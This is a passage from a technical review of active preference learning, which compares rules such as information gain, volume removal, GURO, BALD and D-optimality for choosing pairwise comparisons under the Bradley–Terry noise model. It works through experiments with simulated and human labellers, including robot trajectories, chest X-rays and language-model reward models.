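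Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimization, which often leaves the search stuck at a question that is only locally best. Such a question may be more informative than the identical pair.

Pairs that are merely similar also cause trouble. Suppose a household robot is learning how fast its user wants it to move, and the preferred speed could be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. To split that range in half, the robot would ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A reliable answer would be valuable, but few people could tell the two speeds apart.

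### Asking easy questions

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain. They interpret it as the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, minus the uncertainty the person is expected to have when answering. A question scores highly when the robot can't predict the answer but the person finds it obvious. A pair of identical options scores 0, the lowest possible value. The change adds little computation, since computation grows in the same way for both rules.

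They compared the rules in four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses an object into a basket, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches past obstacles. For each task, they drew 100 random sets of reward weights to stand for 100 people, and the robot chose its questions from 500,000 candidates. They measured success by the angle between the true weights and the weights that remained plausible given the answers. Information gain reduced this angle faster than volume removal in all four tasks. It also led to fewer wrong answers from the simulated people than volume removal did, especially among the early questions, and slightly fewer than random questions did.

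The experiment included a version in which people could also answer "about equal". The probability of this answer depends on δ, the smallest difference a person notices. With δ = 1, the probability of "about equal" for two identical trajectories is 46%, and each of the other answers has a probability of 27%. When the rewards differ by 3, the probability of "about equal" is 10% and the probability of choosing the better trajectory is 88%. The extra option fixes the worst fault of volume removal, because a pair of identical trajectories no longer gets the highest possible score. Such a pair removes 64% of the volume on average, while a pair with three equally likely answers removes 67%. Volume removal performed better with this option, but still worse than information gain.

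The "about equal" option also reduced the number of wrong answers under both rules. To test whether this was its only benefit, Bıyık and colleagues reran the simulations and discarded every "about equal" reply. Learning was slower in three of the four tasks, so the replies themselves had been informative.

The user study involved 15 people for the simulated car and tossing robot and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features by importance, which encouraged consistent answers. Each then answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced which question. After each question, they rated how easy the choice had been on a seven-point scale. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart among these questions, and the difference was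 statistically significant for the car and the tossing robot.

To test whether the robot learned less from easier questions, the researchers ran a final comparison with the car and the tossing robot. Participants watched two final trajectories for each, one optimised for the reward learned through each rule, and said which matched their preferences better. They significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left out the Fetch robot because optimising its movements would have taken too much computation.

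This is good evidence that information gain beats volume removal when people answer the questions. It is weaker evidence that information gain beats picking pairs at random, because the user study had no random condition. The samples were small, and the initial ranking of features may have made participants more consistent than ordinary users would be.

### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues also use information gain to decide when a robot should stop asking questions. They assign each question a penalty, which could reflect the time it takes to answer or how hard it is to interpret, and subtract the penalty from the information gain. The robot asks the question with the highest net value and stops when even that value is negative. They set the penalty level using 100 simulated people and tested the rule on 100 others. The robot stopped close to the point where the total information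 gained, minus the total penalty, was highest.

The paper presents this rule as optimal. The proof relies on information gain being submodular, meaning that a question yields no more information, on average, when asked after other questions than when asked first. So if no question is worth its cost now, no series of questions is either.

That argument works for a series fixed in advance, but a robot can choose its second question after hearing the answer to the first. The rule is therefore a sensible guide, but it can stop too early. Suppose each question carries a penalty of 0.6 bits and the best first question yields 0.53 bits. The robot could use the answer to choose between two follow-up questions, and the right one would yield 0.9 bits. The rule stops before asking anything, although the two questions together would yield 1.43 bits, which is more than their combined penalty of 1.2 bits.

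The 2019 paper stated that choosing one question at a time by information gain comes close to the best possible sequence. In the 2020 version, Bıyık and colleagues say that information gain has no such guarantee, because it isn't submodular once questions can depend on earlier answers. Volume removal has a guarantee, but only for the volume removed before rescaling, and they note that this reveals little about how much the robot has learned.

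### Does subtracting the noise help?

Information gain does not always beat other selection rules. Shin and colleagues compared it with the disagreement of votes in tasks where an agent learns from stored recordings of behaviour. The learner picks pairs of clips from the recordings, requests labels, fits a reward model and then trains a controller on the same recordings. A score of 100 means the controller does as well as one trained on the true reward, and 0 means it does no better than random behaviour.

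With ensembles of networks, disagreement scored higher than information gain on 10 of 16 datasets. Only five of these are a real test of reward learning, because on the other 11 an agent trained with a constant reward does nearly as well as one trained with the true reward. The results on the five, averaged over just three runs, were mixed:

| Task | Random | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
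| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that choosing comparisons by disagreement works best and that it beat random selection on all five tasks, but random selection did much better on the traffic task.

Disagreement may have succeeded partly because of how the labels were produced. A program supplied them and always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so they contained no noise. Each reward model should therefore predict with certainty that the clip it scores higher will win. Every model's entropy is then 0, and the information gain is the entropy of the votes, which ranks comparisons in the same order as f(1 − f). Disagreement was thus equivalent to information gain with the correct noise model,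 while the version labelled "information gain" subtracted noise that the labels didn't contain.

In a pilot study with six people, as in the simulations, disagreement did best in the medium maze, with a raw score of 122.6 compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Six people are too few to show how the rules compare when answers are noisy.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, but on ordinary classification instead of preferences. They used ten public datasets, gave each learner 10% of the data to start and 80% to choose from, and repeated every experiment 1,000 times. They measured ignorance with the support-based measure described earlier. For a classifier that predicts from nearby examples, selecting by ignorance gave the best accuracy and selecting by noise the worst, with random selection and uncertainty sampling in between. For decision trees, selecting by ignorance had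 a larger lead over uncertainty sampling.

With logistic regression, the three uncertainty measures performed about equally, and all were clearly better than random selection. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because logistic regression assumes a straight boundary between the classes, so a few labels fix the boundary and ignorance soon disappears. All three measures would then pick points close to the boundary. They tested the idea by limiting the depth of their decision trees. Selecting by ignorance helped more as the trees were allowed to grow deeper and so made fewer assumptions.

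This result seems to conflict with the robot experiments, because a Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of features is a logistic regression on the differences between two items' features. The difference in results probably comes from the choice of candidates. A robot that generates half a million pairs will produce many pairs of nearly identical items, whose feature differences are close to zero. Every setting of the weights predicts about 50% for such a pair, so uncertainty sampling can pick only these pairs for a long time. A dataset of a few hundred patients or banknotes may contain few cases like that. Uncertainty sampling is therefore reasonable for a simple model and a pool with few near-duplicates, but risky when the learner can generate its own questions.

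### Questions a person cannot answer

Noise in the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the reward gap, but a question can be hard for other reasons. Two driving routes may differ greatly in value and still be difficult to compare because one is safer and the other more scenic. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) uses a language model to detect such cases. An acquisition function first ranks the candidate questions. The language model then checks the top-ranked questions in order and, based on what the person has said about the difficulty of earlier questions, selects the first one it predicts they can answer.

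Screening questions with a language model improves on taking the top question only if the model classifies them better than chance, meaning that the share of unanswerable questions it rejects and the share of answerable ones it accepts add up to more than 1. On 500 test questions about routes, the small model Mistral-7B rejected 30% of the unanswerable ones and accepted 65% of the answerable ones, for a total of 0.95, which is below the threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 62% and 72%, for a total of 1.34, and Mahmud and colleagues used it for the main experiment.

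About 64% of all the routing questions were answerable, compared with only 43% of those the acquisition function ranked highest, so the ranking favoured questions people could not answer. Screening by the language model raised the share of answerable questions among the top-ranked ones to 58%. In a second environment, a robot doing household tasks, only about 20% of the top-ranked questions were answerable. Screening there gave two or three more answers out of 30 questions and a modest gain in accuracy.

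The acquisition function may have created part of the problem that the language model then solved. For each plausible setting of the parameters, the formula takes the probability of the less likely answer, then averages these probabilities over the posterior to measure expected noise. It gives A 0.5, C 0.205 and B 0.1, so it ranks the uninformative comparison first and the most informative one last. Information gain would have removed many of the near-ties without a language model, and Mahmud and colleagues say that other acquisition functions can replace the one they used.

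The people in these experiments were also simulated. They could not answer when the two options were too close on the two considerations that mattered most to them, and real users may find different questions hard. The results show that a language model can learn to recognise one kind of hard question, but not that it would recognise the questions real people cannot answer.

### When the noise model is wrong

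The main objection to information gain is that it subtracts only the noise the model predicts. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their model of human choice limits their approach.

Suppose the model predicts probabilities of 90% and 10% for comparison B under the two settings. But the two items are long technical answers that people skim, so the true probabilities are 60% and 40%. The learner calculates that a label will provide 0.53 bits, when it would actually provide 0.03. It therefore requests B, even though C, at 0.21 bits, would be a much better choice.

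The learner will also update too strongly on the answers. If three labels in a row favour the first item, it raises the weight of the matching setting from 50% to 99.9%, whereas the true probabilities justify only 77%. Its estimated ignorance about B is then close to zero, so it requests other comparisons and may never collect the labels that would correct the mistake.

Errors in the other direction are harder to notice, as with the group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The Bradley–Terry model ends up treating all the uncertainty about the group's answers as noise, so information gain is zero for every pair. A learner that follows the rule then has no reason to request more comparisons, even though the answers are 90% predictable.

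One remedy is to learn the noise along with the preferences. Bıyık and colleagues tried this with δ, the smallest difference a person notices, by giving each of 100 simulated people a different value and hiding it from the robot. The robot chose questions that would be informative about the reward weights and δ together, so it spent part of its effort on δ. Choosing questions only for what they reveal about the weights would have taken more computation, because it requires a fresh set of sampled weights for every candidate value of δ. The robot learned more slowly than when it knew δ, but it still did better than a robot that didn't offer the "about equal" option. The same method can estimate how reliable a person's choices are in general.

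They also suggest putting a larger weight on the noise term, so that the robot tends to choose questions it predicts will be very easy. That makes sense if people are less reliable than the model assumes. But if they are more reliable, the larger weight makes the learner avoid even more of the comparisons it wrongly treats as noisy.

Learning δ or a reliability number helps only if the noise has a form the model allows. Neither would show that people skim long answers and read short ones carefully, unless the model could represent length. Finding errors like this requires labels for comparisons that selecting by information gain would leave out, such as a random sample of pairs or repeated questions to the same person.

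## Is a noisy comparison always a poor one to request?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, among pairs whose reward gaps are equally uncertain, the pair with the noisiest answer gives the most information. This holds even though information gain subtracts the expected noise from the total uncertainty, so a learner should not avoid a comparison just because its answer is unpredictable.

### Why a near-tie is informative

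How precisely a label lets us estimate the gap Δ between two items depends on the slope of the logistic curve and the variance of the label. The slope, σ′(Δ), is how quickly the probability p of an answer changes with the gap. The variance, p(1 − p), matters because random variation makes small changes in p harder to detect. Fisher information is the squared slope divided by the variance.

On the logistic curve, the slope at any point happens to equal p(1 − p), the variance of the label at that point. So

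Fisher information about Δ = σ′(Δ)² / (p(1 − p)) = p(1 − p).

As two items get closer, a comparison between them becomes noisier but also more informative. The higher variance alone would reduce the information, because the variance is in the denominator, but the slope grows by the same factor and is squared. The information is 0.25 for an exact tie, 0.105 for a gap of 2 and 0.018 for a gap of 4.

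After n labels for one pair, the standard error of its estimated gap is roughly 1/√(nI), where I is the Fisher information from one label. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes about 16 labels at a tie, 38 at a gap of 2 and 226 at a gap of 4. At a gap of 4, the weaker item wins only about one comparison in 56, and the learner needs these upsets to estimate how large the gap is.

All this assumes that the learner is equally unsure about each gap. A label is worthless at any noise level if the learner already knows the gap, so the learner must also consider s, the standard deviation of its estimate of the gap. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, Shen and colleagues write the Fisher information about the weights as p(1 − p) times the outer product of the two items' feature difference with itself. A good comparison therefore pairs items that differ widely in their features but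 only moderately in their rewards.

Suppose a navigation app is learning how much its user values speed and scenery, and the two weights are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The app asks the user to compare two routes, one of which is faster by one unit and less scenic by one unit. The user may be almost indifferent between them, but s is 0.71, and the answer helps show how much scenery the user would give up for speed. If the routes differ by only a tenth of a unit on each feature, the user may be just as indifferent, but s is 0.07 and the answer provides about a hundredth of the information.

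The pair of identical trajectories that ruined volume removal is the extreme case, with s equal to zero, and comparison A is another.

### What errors reveal about the size of a gap

If a radiologist who never makes a mistake compares three X-rays, numbered from most to least severe disease, the radiologist will always pick the first over the second and the second over the third. The answers would be the same whether the second were almost as severe as the first or almost as mild as the third. Any scores in the right order can fit these answers, and maximum likelihood has no finite solution, because widening the gaps between the scores always makes the answers more probable.

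A radiologist who sometimes errs provides more information than one who never does, because the error rates show how far apart the X-rays are as well as their order. If the first X-ray wins 73% of its comparisons with the second, and the second wins 95% of its comparisons with the third, the gaps are about 1 and 3 in log-odds. This is Thurstone's idea of measuring distance by how often judges confuse two things.

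Errors don't help someone who needs only the order, because a radiologist who makes mistakes must give more answers than a perfect one to establish it. Perfect answers can also reveal more than the order when scores depend on shared features. For example, a driver who gives up a scenic road to save ten minutes, but not to save five, shows that the scenery is worth between five and ten minutes to them. However, perfect answers cannot reveal the overall scale of the weights, because multiplying every weight by ten would leave the answers unchanged.

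Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove a related result for people who make decisions without knowing all the facts. In one of their examples, an emergency doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the loss from treating a healthy patient is c and the loss from missing a heart attack is 1 − c, the doctor minimises the expected loss by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor who treats when that probability is 20% or more acts as if a missed heart attack were four times as bad as a needless treatment.

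An observer who knows each patient's probability can therefore find c by finding where the doctor's decisions switch. The number of decisions needed grows in proportion to 1/(kε), where ε is the desired precision and k is the density of patients whose probability is near the threshold. If every patient's condition is obvious, the doctor treats all those with heart attacks and nobody else, whatever c is, so no number of decisions would reveal c. Likewise, nobody would quarantine a traveller whose negative test was certain to be right. But people may disagree about a traveller with symptoms and no test, and their choices show how they weigh public health against individual freedom.

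Laidlaw and Russell extend the result to some decision-makers who fall short of the best possible rule, for example because they ignore part of the evidence. Their setting differs from preference learning in that the observer does not choose the cases, and the uncertainty is about the patient's condition, while an ideal doctor's response to given evidence is not random. The parallel is that the informative cases are near-ties. When a patient's probability is close to c, treating and not treating have almost the same expected cost.

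### Noise that does not come from the gap

Comparisons between nearly equal options are noisy but informative, because the probability of choosing one option changes fastest with the difference in value when that difference is near zero. Other sources of noise make this probability less sensitive to the difference, which makes a comparison worse to request.

One such source of noise is a judge who is less sensitive to differences. If the judge's reliability is β, the probability of the answer is σ(βΔ) and the Fisher information about Δ is β²σ′(βΔ), so halving β leaves a quarter of the information at a tie. Another source is lapses, in which the judge answers at random. If a share r of the answers is random, the slope of the answer probability is multiplied by 1 − r. At a tie the variance of the answer stays at 0.25, so (1 − r)² of the information remains, or 36% when 40% of answers are random.

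| True gap | Ordinary judge | Judge with β = 0.5 | 40% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.0007 |

In the first row, all three judges choose each item half the time. Their labels have the same variance and entropy, but the ordinary judge's label carries four times as much information as the insensitive judge's. The learner therefore needs to know how steeply a judge's answers depend on the gap to tell how informative a label is. Estimating that steepness from the labels is a separate problem.

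The other rows show that, contrary to intuition, easy questions are not necessarily the safe choice for unreliable judges. Random answers do the most harm when the gap is large, leaving 19% of the information at a gap of 2 and 4% at a gap of 4. The information about a large gap comes mostly from how rarely the weaker item wins, and when two answers in five are random, most of its wins come from those random answers. The insensitive judge, however, gives more information about a gap of 4 than the ordinary judge does, because the ordinary judge almost always picks the better item.

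Lapses may do less damage to a ranking than these figures suggest. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, study the ranking of school essays and similar work by pairwise judgement. In their simulations with moderate noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices had little effect on the ranking. By the formula above, this many random choices leaves 49% of the information at a tie, so the standard error of a gap grows by about 43%. That increase changes the order only of items that were already hard to separate.

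The same simulations suggest that the best rule depends on how much noise there is. Jayasinghe and colleagues found that choosing pairs by their entropy recovered the ranking best at low to moderate noise. At the highest noise levels, they got better rankings by requesting the comparison expected to most increase the spread of the estimated scores relative to their uncertainty.

### Three scores for one comparison

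If the noise does come from the gap, we still have to decide how much weight to give a near-tie compared with a pair whose gap is larger but less certain. Several of the acquisition functions already described assign different relative weights to these pairs, and the differences are easy to see when s is small.

Suppose the learner's belief about a gap is bell-shaped, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The simplest score is the gap's variance, s², which leaves out the noise in the answer.

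For information gain, the learner works with the precision of its estimate, 1/s². A label adds its Fisher information, so the precision rises to about 1/s² + σ′(μ). The entropy of a bell-shaped belief depends on the logarithm of its standard deviation, and it falls by

½ ln(1 + σ′(μ)s²) ≈ ½σ′(μ)s².

The result is in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm and equal to 1.44 bits. In *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) derive the general form of both expressions for models with many parameters and for batches of labels, and show that the second is never smaller than the first.

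The third score is the variance of the predicted probability. The logistic curve is almost straight close to μ, so a spread of s in the gap becomes a spread of about σ′(μ)s in the probability, with variance of about σ′(μ)²s².

Apart from the factor of one half, the three scores differ only in how many times s² is multiplied by σ′(μ), which is also the noise. This factor is absent from the variance of the gap, appears once in information gain and appears twice in the variance of the predicted probability. For equal s, a noisier comparison therefore scores higher on information gain, and its advantage is even larger on the variance of the predicted probability. To match a tie, a pair with an estimated gap of 2 must have an s about 1.5 times as large on information gain and 2.4 times as large on the variance of the predicted probability.

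For example, the model might rate the items in pair X as equal, with s = 0.5, and estimate a gap of 2 between the items in pair Y, with s = 0.8.

| Score (approximate) | X: μ = 0, s = 0.5 | Y: μ = 2, s = 0.8 | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the gap, s² | 0.25 | 0.64 | Y |
| Information gain, ½σ′(μ)s², nats | 0.031 | 0.034 | Y |
| Variance of the predicted probability, σ′(μ)²s² | 0.016 | 0.007 | X |

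Y's mean estimate lies 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the learner is already 99.4% sure which item in Y is better. A label for Y would mostly refine its estimate of how much better that item is. For X, the learner has no idea which item is better, so a label would help it find out. Information gain counts both kinds of learning equally, while the variance of the predicted probability gives more weight to pairs whose outcome is still uncertain.

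These figures are approximations. Numerical integration gives an information gain of 0.029 nats for X and 0.035 for Y, and variances of 0.014 for X and 0.009 for Y, so the rankings stay the same. The formulas are less reliable when s is larger. For comparison B, where s is 2.2, the simple formula gives an information gain of 0.87 bits, but the true value is 0.53. The version with the logarithm gives 0.57 bits.

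The simple formula also overstates the value of a batch when a learner sums it over the comparisons. Ten copies of Y would score 0.34 nats in total, but their joint value under the logarithm is only 0.26, because each label reduces the information the next can add. Kirsch and Gal give the more basic warning that a single bell curve may describe the posterior of a large network poorly, especially when there are few data.

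### Choosing comparisons to put items in order

Bergström and colleagues arrive at the third score by asking which comparisons lead to a correct ordering. They measure the ordering error, the share of all pairs that the fitted model misorders. Their model computes each item's score as a weighted sum of d features.

The analysis starts with a single pair. A model gets the order of a pair wrong only if its estimated probability for that pair is on the wrong side of one half, so the error in the estimate must be larger than the distance m between the true probability and one half. Bergström and colleagues show that after T labels, the chance of such an error is at most 2dT(a + b), where

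a = exp(−m² / (8dC σ′(μ)²s²)) and b = exp(−m / (dC s²)).

The constant C depends mainly on how large the features and weights can be. The term a usually dominates and depends on the pair through σ′(μ)s, the square root of the third score. Halving σ′(μ)s makes the exponent four times as large.

This leads to a bound on the error of the whole ordering. If a and b now stand for the values for the worst pair, the probability that the ordering error reaches some level ε is at most about 4dT(a + b)/(εn) for n items. To make this bound small, a learner has to reduce the largest value of σ′(μ)s among all the pairs. The estimate of the gap must therefore be more certain for a noisy pair than for an easy one.

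GURO (greedy uncertainty reduction for ordering) does this one label at a time. It requests the pair with the largest σ′(μ)s, refits the model and repeats. A second version, BayesGURO, samples parameters from the posterior and requests the pair whose predicted probabilities vary most. The two versions rank pairs the same way to a first approximation. BayesGURO is better suited to batches because it samples randomly, whereas GURO would fill a batch with copies of one pair.

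The bound motivates GURO but does not guarantee that it works, because the proof assumes the comparisons are fixed in advance, while GURO chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers. Bergström and colleagues say that proving a bound for a specific selection rule is still an open problem, as is whether GURO is the best possible rule.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* also aims to get the direction of every comparison right, and it too argues for requesting near-ties. It puts a confidence interval around each estimated gap. If the interval lies entirely above or below zero, the direction is settled and the pair needs no more labels, however wide the interval is. The paper's simple rule scores each pair by the interval's half-width minus the absolute value of the estimated gap, and requests the pair with the highest score. With a half-width of 2s, X scores 1.0 and Y scores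 −0.4, so under this rule Y needs no more labels.

To show how many labels this can save, they consider d unrelated comparisons, one with a small gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. Under a rule based only on the width of the intervals, the number of labels needed grows as d/ε², because the rule refines every gap to the precision that only the near-tie requires. Under their own rule, it grows as d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1, these expressions are 10,000 and 200, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

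They also present a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee. The guarantee requires labels whose selection did not depend on earlier answers, so the algorithm finishes by requesting labels again for all the comparisons from its main rounds.

Each label about a near-tie is informative, but settling the order takes many of them. If the true gap is 0.1, the better item wins only 52.5% of the time, and reducing the standard error to half the gap takes about 1,600 labels. The rule based on intervals could use most of the available labels on one such pair, because every settled pair has a negative score. GURO switches to other pairs sooner. If the estimated gaps do not change and the two pairs share no parameters, it requests X 20 times before s has fallen far enough for Y to score higher. Whether the order of two nearly equal items is worth even 20 labels depends on the purpose of the model.

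### Simulated X-rays

The first test of GURO used chest X-rays from a public competition, labelled with the patients' ages. Bergström and colleagues extracted 35 features from each image with an existing neural network, fitted a weighted sum of these features to the ages, and used that sum as the true score. A program then answered comparisons according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the noise set so that a ten-year difference in fitted age counted as a gap of 1. An X-ray therefore won 73% of its comparisons against one with a fitted age ten years lower, and about 52% when the difference was one year.

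Each run drew 200 images, which form 19,900 pairs, and allowed 2,000 comparisons. On average over 100 runs, GURO and BayesGURO ordered the images better than all the other methods, which included uniform random selection, BALD and CoLSTIM (a rule designed to find the best items). BALD improved about as fast as GURO at first and then plateaued.

A further test on the same task used NormMin, which is GURO without the factor σ′(μ). NormMin requests the pair with the largest s, so it ranks pairs by the variance of the gap and ignores noise. It did worse than GURO and appeared to do worse than random selection. The rule that most strongly favours noisy comparisons did best on this task, where the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

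Bergström and colleagues also checked whether the models could order new images. They took 300 X-rays, let each method request comparisons among the younger half of the patients, and tested it on the older half. All the methods ordered the older patients less well than the younger ones, but the average difference in error between the two groups was smallest for GURO and BayesGURO.

### Why did BALD stop improving?

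Bergström and colleagues think the plateau most likely occurs because BALD actively avoids comparisons with noisy answers. The formulas support only the weaker claim that BALD gives near-ties less weight than GURO does. Information gain rises with noise when s is equal, so BALD should not avoid near-ties merely because their answers are noisy. In the example with X and Y, a learner that follows the approximate information gain requests Y twice and then X, whereas GURO first requests 20 labels for X. Such differences could add up when many neighbouring images are still in the wrong order.

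The way they calculated information gain may also have contributed. The expected noise has no exact formula under the logistic model, so they approximated the entropy of an answer at gap x as exp(−x²/(8 ln 2)) bits. This is accurate for small gaps but falls too quickly for large ones. At a gap of 3, the true entropy is 0.28 bits and the approximation gives 0.20. A learner that uses the approximation subtracts too little noise, so it gives a pair with a gap of 3 a score of 0.08 bits even if the gap is known exactly and a label would add no information. It gives a tie with s = 0.5 only 0.04 bits.

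The error matters more as training goes on. Real information gain shrinks with s, but the spurious 0.08 bits remain, so the learner would increasingly request pairs that are far apart and already in the right order. In the X-ray task, a gap of 3 corresponds to 30 years of fitted age, and a varied group of patients would contain many such pairs. The last line of the derivation also drops a factor of 2 from an exponent, which would enlarge the error if the code also dropped it.

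This error would produce a fast start followed by a plateau, but the explanation from Bergström and colleagues would also account for that pattern. Repeating the experiment with the entropy computed numerically would distinguish between the two explanations. Until then, the plateau is weak evidence against information gain itself, although GURO's advantage over random selection and NormMin does not depend on how BALD was calculated.

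### Comparisons labelled by people

Three further tests used answers that people had already given. In ImageClarity, annotators compared 100 versions of one picture with different amounts of distortion. In WiscAds, annotators read pairs drawn from 935 political advertisements and chose the one that was more negative about an opponent. In IMDB-WIKI-SbS, annotators saw photographs of two people and said who looked older. Filtering left 6,072 photographs. The three datasets contain about 28,000, 9,500 and 110,000 comparisons, respectively.

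Most of these comparisons have no known correct answer, so Bergström and colleagues set aside 10% of the labels in each run and counted how often the fitted model's predictions differed from them. This error rate can't reach zero, because annotators sometimes disagree. They averaged it over 100 runs for each of the first two datasets and 10 for the third.

In all the experiments, GURO did as well as or better than the other methods. For ImageClarity, the choice of rule made only a modest difference. For the advertisements and the faces, models that used only features improved quickly and then stalled, because the features held only enough information for a rough order. BALD stalled at a higher error than both GURO and random selection.

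Bergström and colleagues also tried a hybrid model, which adds a separate adjustable number to each item's score to capture whatever the features miss. It improved as quickly as the features-only model and then kept improving, whichever rule chose the comparisons. BALD's disadvantage was smaller with the hybrid model. The researchers suggest that the extra parameters lead BALD to attribute more of its errors to ignorance, so at first it avoids fewer noisy comparisons. A larger s would also make the error in BALD's entropy formula less important. Late in the runs on faces, BALD showed signs of falling behind again.

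In one more experiment on the face data, 3,072 of the photographs joined the pool only after 10,000 comparisons. Error rose very slightly for the model with features alone, moderately for the hybrid model, and sharply for TrueSkill, a rating system that learns a separate score for each item from that item's results alone.

Because the labels already existed, a learner could request only pairs that annotators had compared, and each label left the pool after use. Bergström and colleagues acknowledge that this made the different rules select similar comparisons, and they call for tests that collect labels live. The advertisements form 436,645 pairs, and the dataset has labels for about 2% of them, drawn at random, so a rule that favors particular near-ties would seldom find them in the pool. Each run had about 8,600 labels and each rule used 5,000, so any two rules had at least 1,400 in common.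 The human data therefore probably understate how much the rules differ, and they cannot show how well people would answer if GURO could request whichever pairs it ranks highest.

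## How does the purpose of the model change the best comparison?

GURO, the rule that did best on the X-rays, is designed to put every pair in the right order. Many preference models are built for other purposes. A transport researcher may want to know exactly how much people value speed and scenery. A chatbot that drafts 100 answers and sends the highest-scoring one needs to find the best draft, and the order of the other 99 doesn't matter. A robot that learns by trial and error needs reliable scores for the movements it might try next.

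How much a near-tie matters differs between these jobs. Suppose pair J has an estimated gap of μ = 0.05 with standard deviation s = 0.1, and pair K has values ten times as large, μ = 0.5 and s = 1. In each pair the estimate is half a standard deviation above zero, so if the belief about the gap is normally distributed, there is a 31% chance that the item with the higher estimate is the worse one.

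An ordering counts the two possible errors equally. A decision does not, because choosing the worse item costs the difference between the two rewards. If the learner picks the item with the higher estimate, its expected loss is

s·φ(μ/s) − μ·Φ(−μ/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of a point. The loss is 0.020 for J and 0.198 for K. The table adds a pair L, whose gap is large but just as uncertain as K's.

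| | J: μ = 0.05, s = 0.1 | K: μ = 0.5, s = 1 | L: μ = 3, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, nats | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Chance of the wrong order | 31% | 31% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss | 0.020 | 0.198 | 0.0004 |

K is the best pair to start with for all these purposes, but the next step depends on the purpose. Someone estimating parameters would turn to L, which offers about 20 times as much information as J. Someone who needs the order would ignore L and work on J. Someone who only has to choose an item might stop, because settling J would gain at most 0.020 and would take many labels. Halving s takes about 1,200 labels for J, compared with 13 for K. When the model is training a robot, even K's larger loss matters only if the robot will ever choose between those two movements.

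### Estimating the parameters

Shen and colleagues choose batches of comparisons by D-optimality, a rule from the statistical theory of experimental design. They add up the Fisher information from all the comparisons in a batch, which gives a matrix with one row and column per weight, and look for the batch whose matrix has the largest determinant. A larger determinant means that the weights that remain plausible occupy a smaller volume.

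Suppose a reward model has two features, tone and accuracy, and the batch holds two comparisons. If both pairs differ only in tone, the determinant is zero, because the labels provide no information about accuracy. If one pair differs by one unit of tone and the other by one unit of accuracy, and both have a reward gap of zero, the determinant is 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.063. If the accuracy pair has a reward gap of 4 instead, the determinant falls to 0.004. The rule therefore favours batches that cover different features and avoid pairs with large reward gaps.

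Experimental design also offers rules for other goals. A-optimality minimises the sum of the variances of the weights, and G-optimality minimises the variance of the predictions for items that the user names in advance. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimality partly because it doesn't require the user to name those items, so it suits someone who doesn't yet know which predictions will matter.

To apply the rule to a neural network, they treat the inputs to the last layer as the features. They can't check every possible batch from 20,000 candidates, so they start with all of them included, calculate how much the determinant depends on each one, and take those with the largest effect. This shortcut weakens the protection against repetition, because two identical pairs have the same effect on the determinant and can both be chosen.

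Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing comparisons, using answers from three language models to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models supplied the labels. The researchers measured how well the new reward model ordered 500 answers to each test prompt and how good its top-ranked answer was, which correspond to two of the purposes above. D-optimality, and a version that also counts the information in earlier labels, did better than the other six rules on both measures and gave steadier results. Both improved further with smaller batches.

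One of the losing rules picks the pair with the largest predicted gap, which Shen and colleagues describe as a way to find high-reward answers. It did not win even on the quality of the model's favourite answer, probably because the test prompts were new. With a fixed set of items, a learner can drop an item once it is clearly not the best. But finding the best answer to an unfamiliar prompt requires weights that generalise, so estimating parameters and choosing well are more closely related than the example of J, K and L suggests.

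### Finding the best item

When the set of items is fixed, the learner can use the knowledge gradient to calculate directly how much a label is expected to improve its final choice. Without further labels, the learner would choose the item with the highest estimated score. For each of the two possible answers to a comparison, it calculates what the estimates would become and finds the new highest estimate. The knowledge gradient is the average of these two highest estimates, weighted by the probability of each answer, minus the current highest estimate.

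Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found an exact formula for this calculation, which earlier work had only approximated. They use a Gaussian process, a model that holds a joint bell-shaped belief about the scores of all items and expects similar items to have similar scores. The probability of an answer follows the normal curve instead of the logistic one. If item 1 beats item 2, the estimated score of any item x rises by

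(φ(τ)/Φ(τ)) · Cov[x, gap] / √(s² + 1), with τ = μ/√(s² + 1).

Here Cov[x, gap] is the covariance between the score of x and the gap between items 1 and 2. A comparison can therefore change the estimate for an item it did not include. The belief after the label is no longer bell-shaped, but its mean is still easy to calculate. The starting belief remains an approximation.

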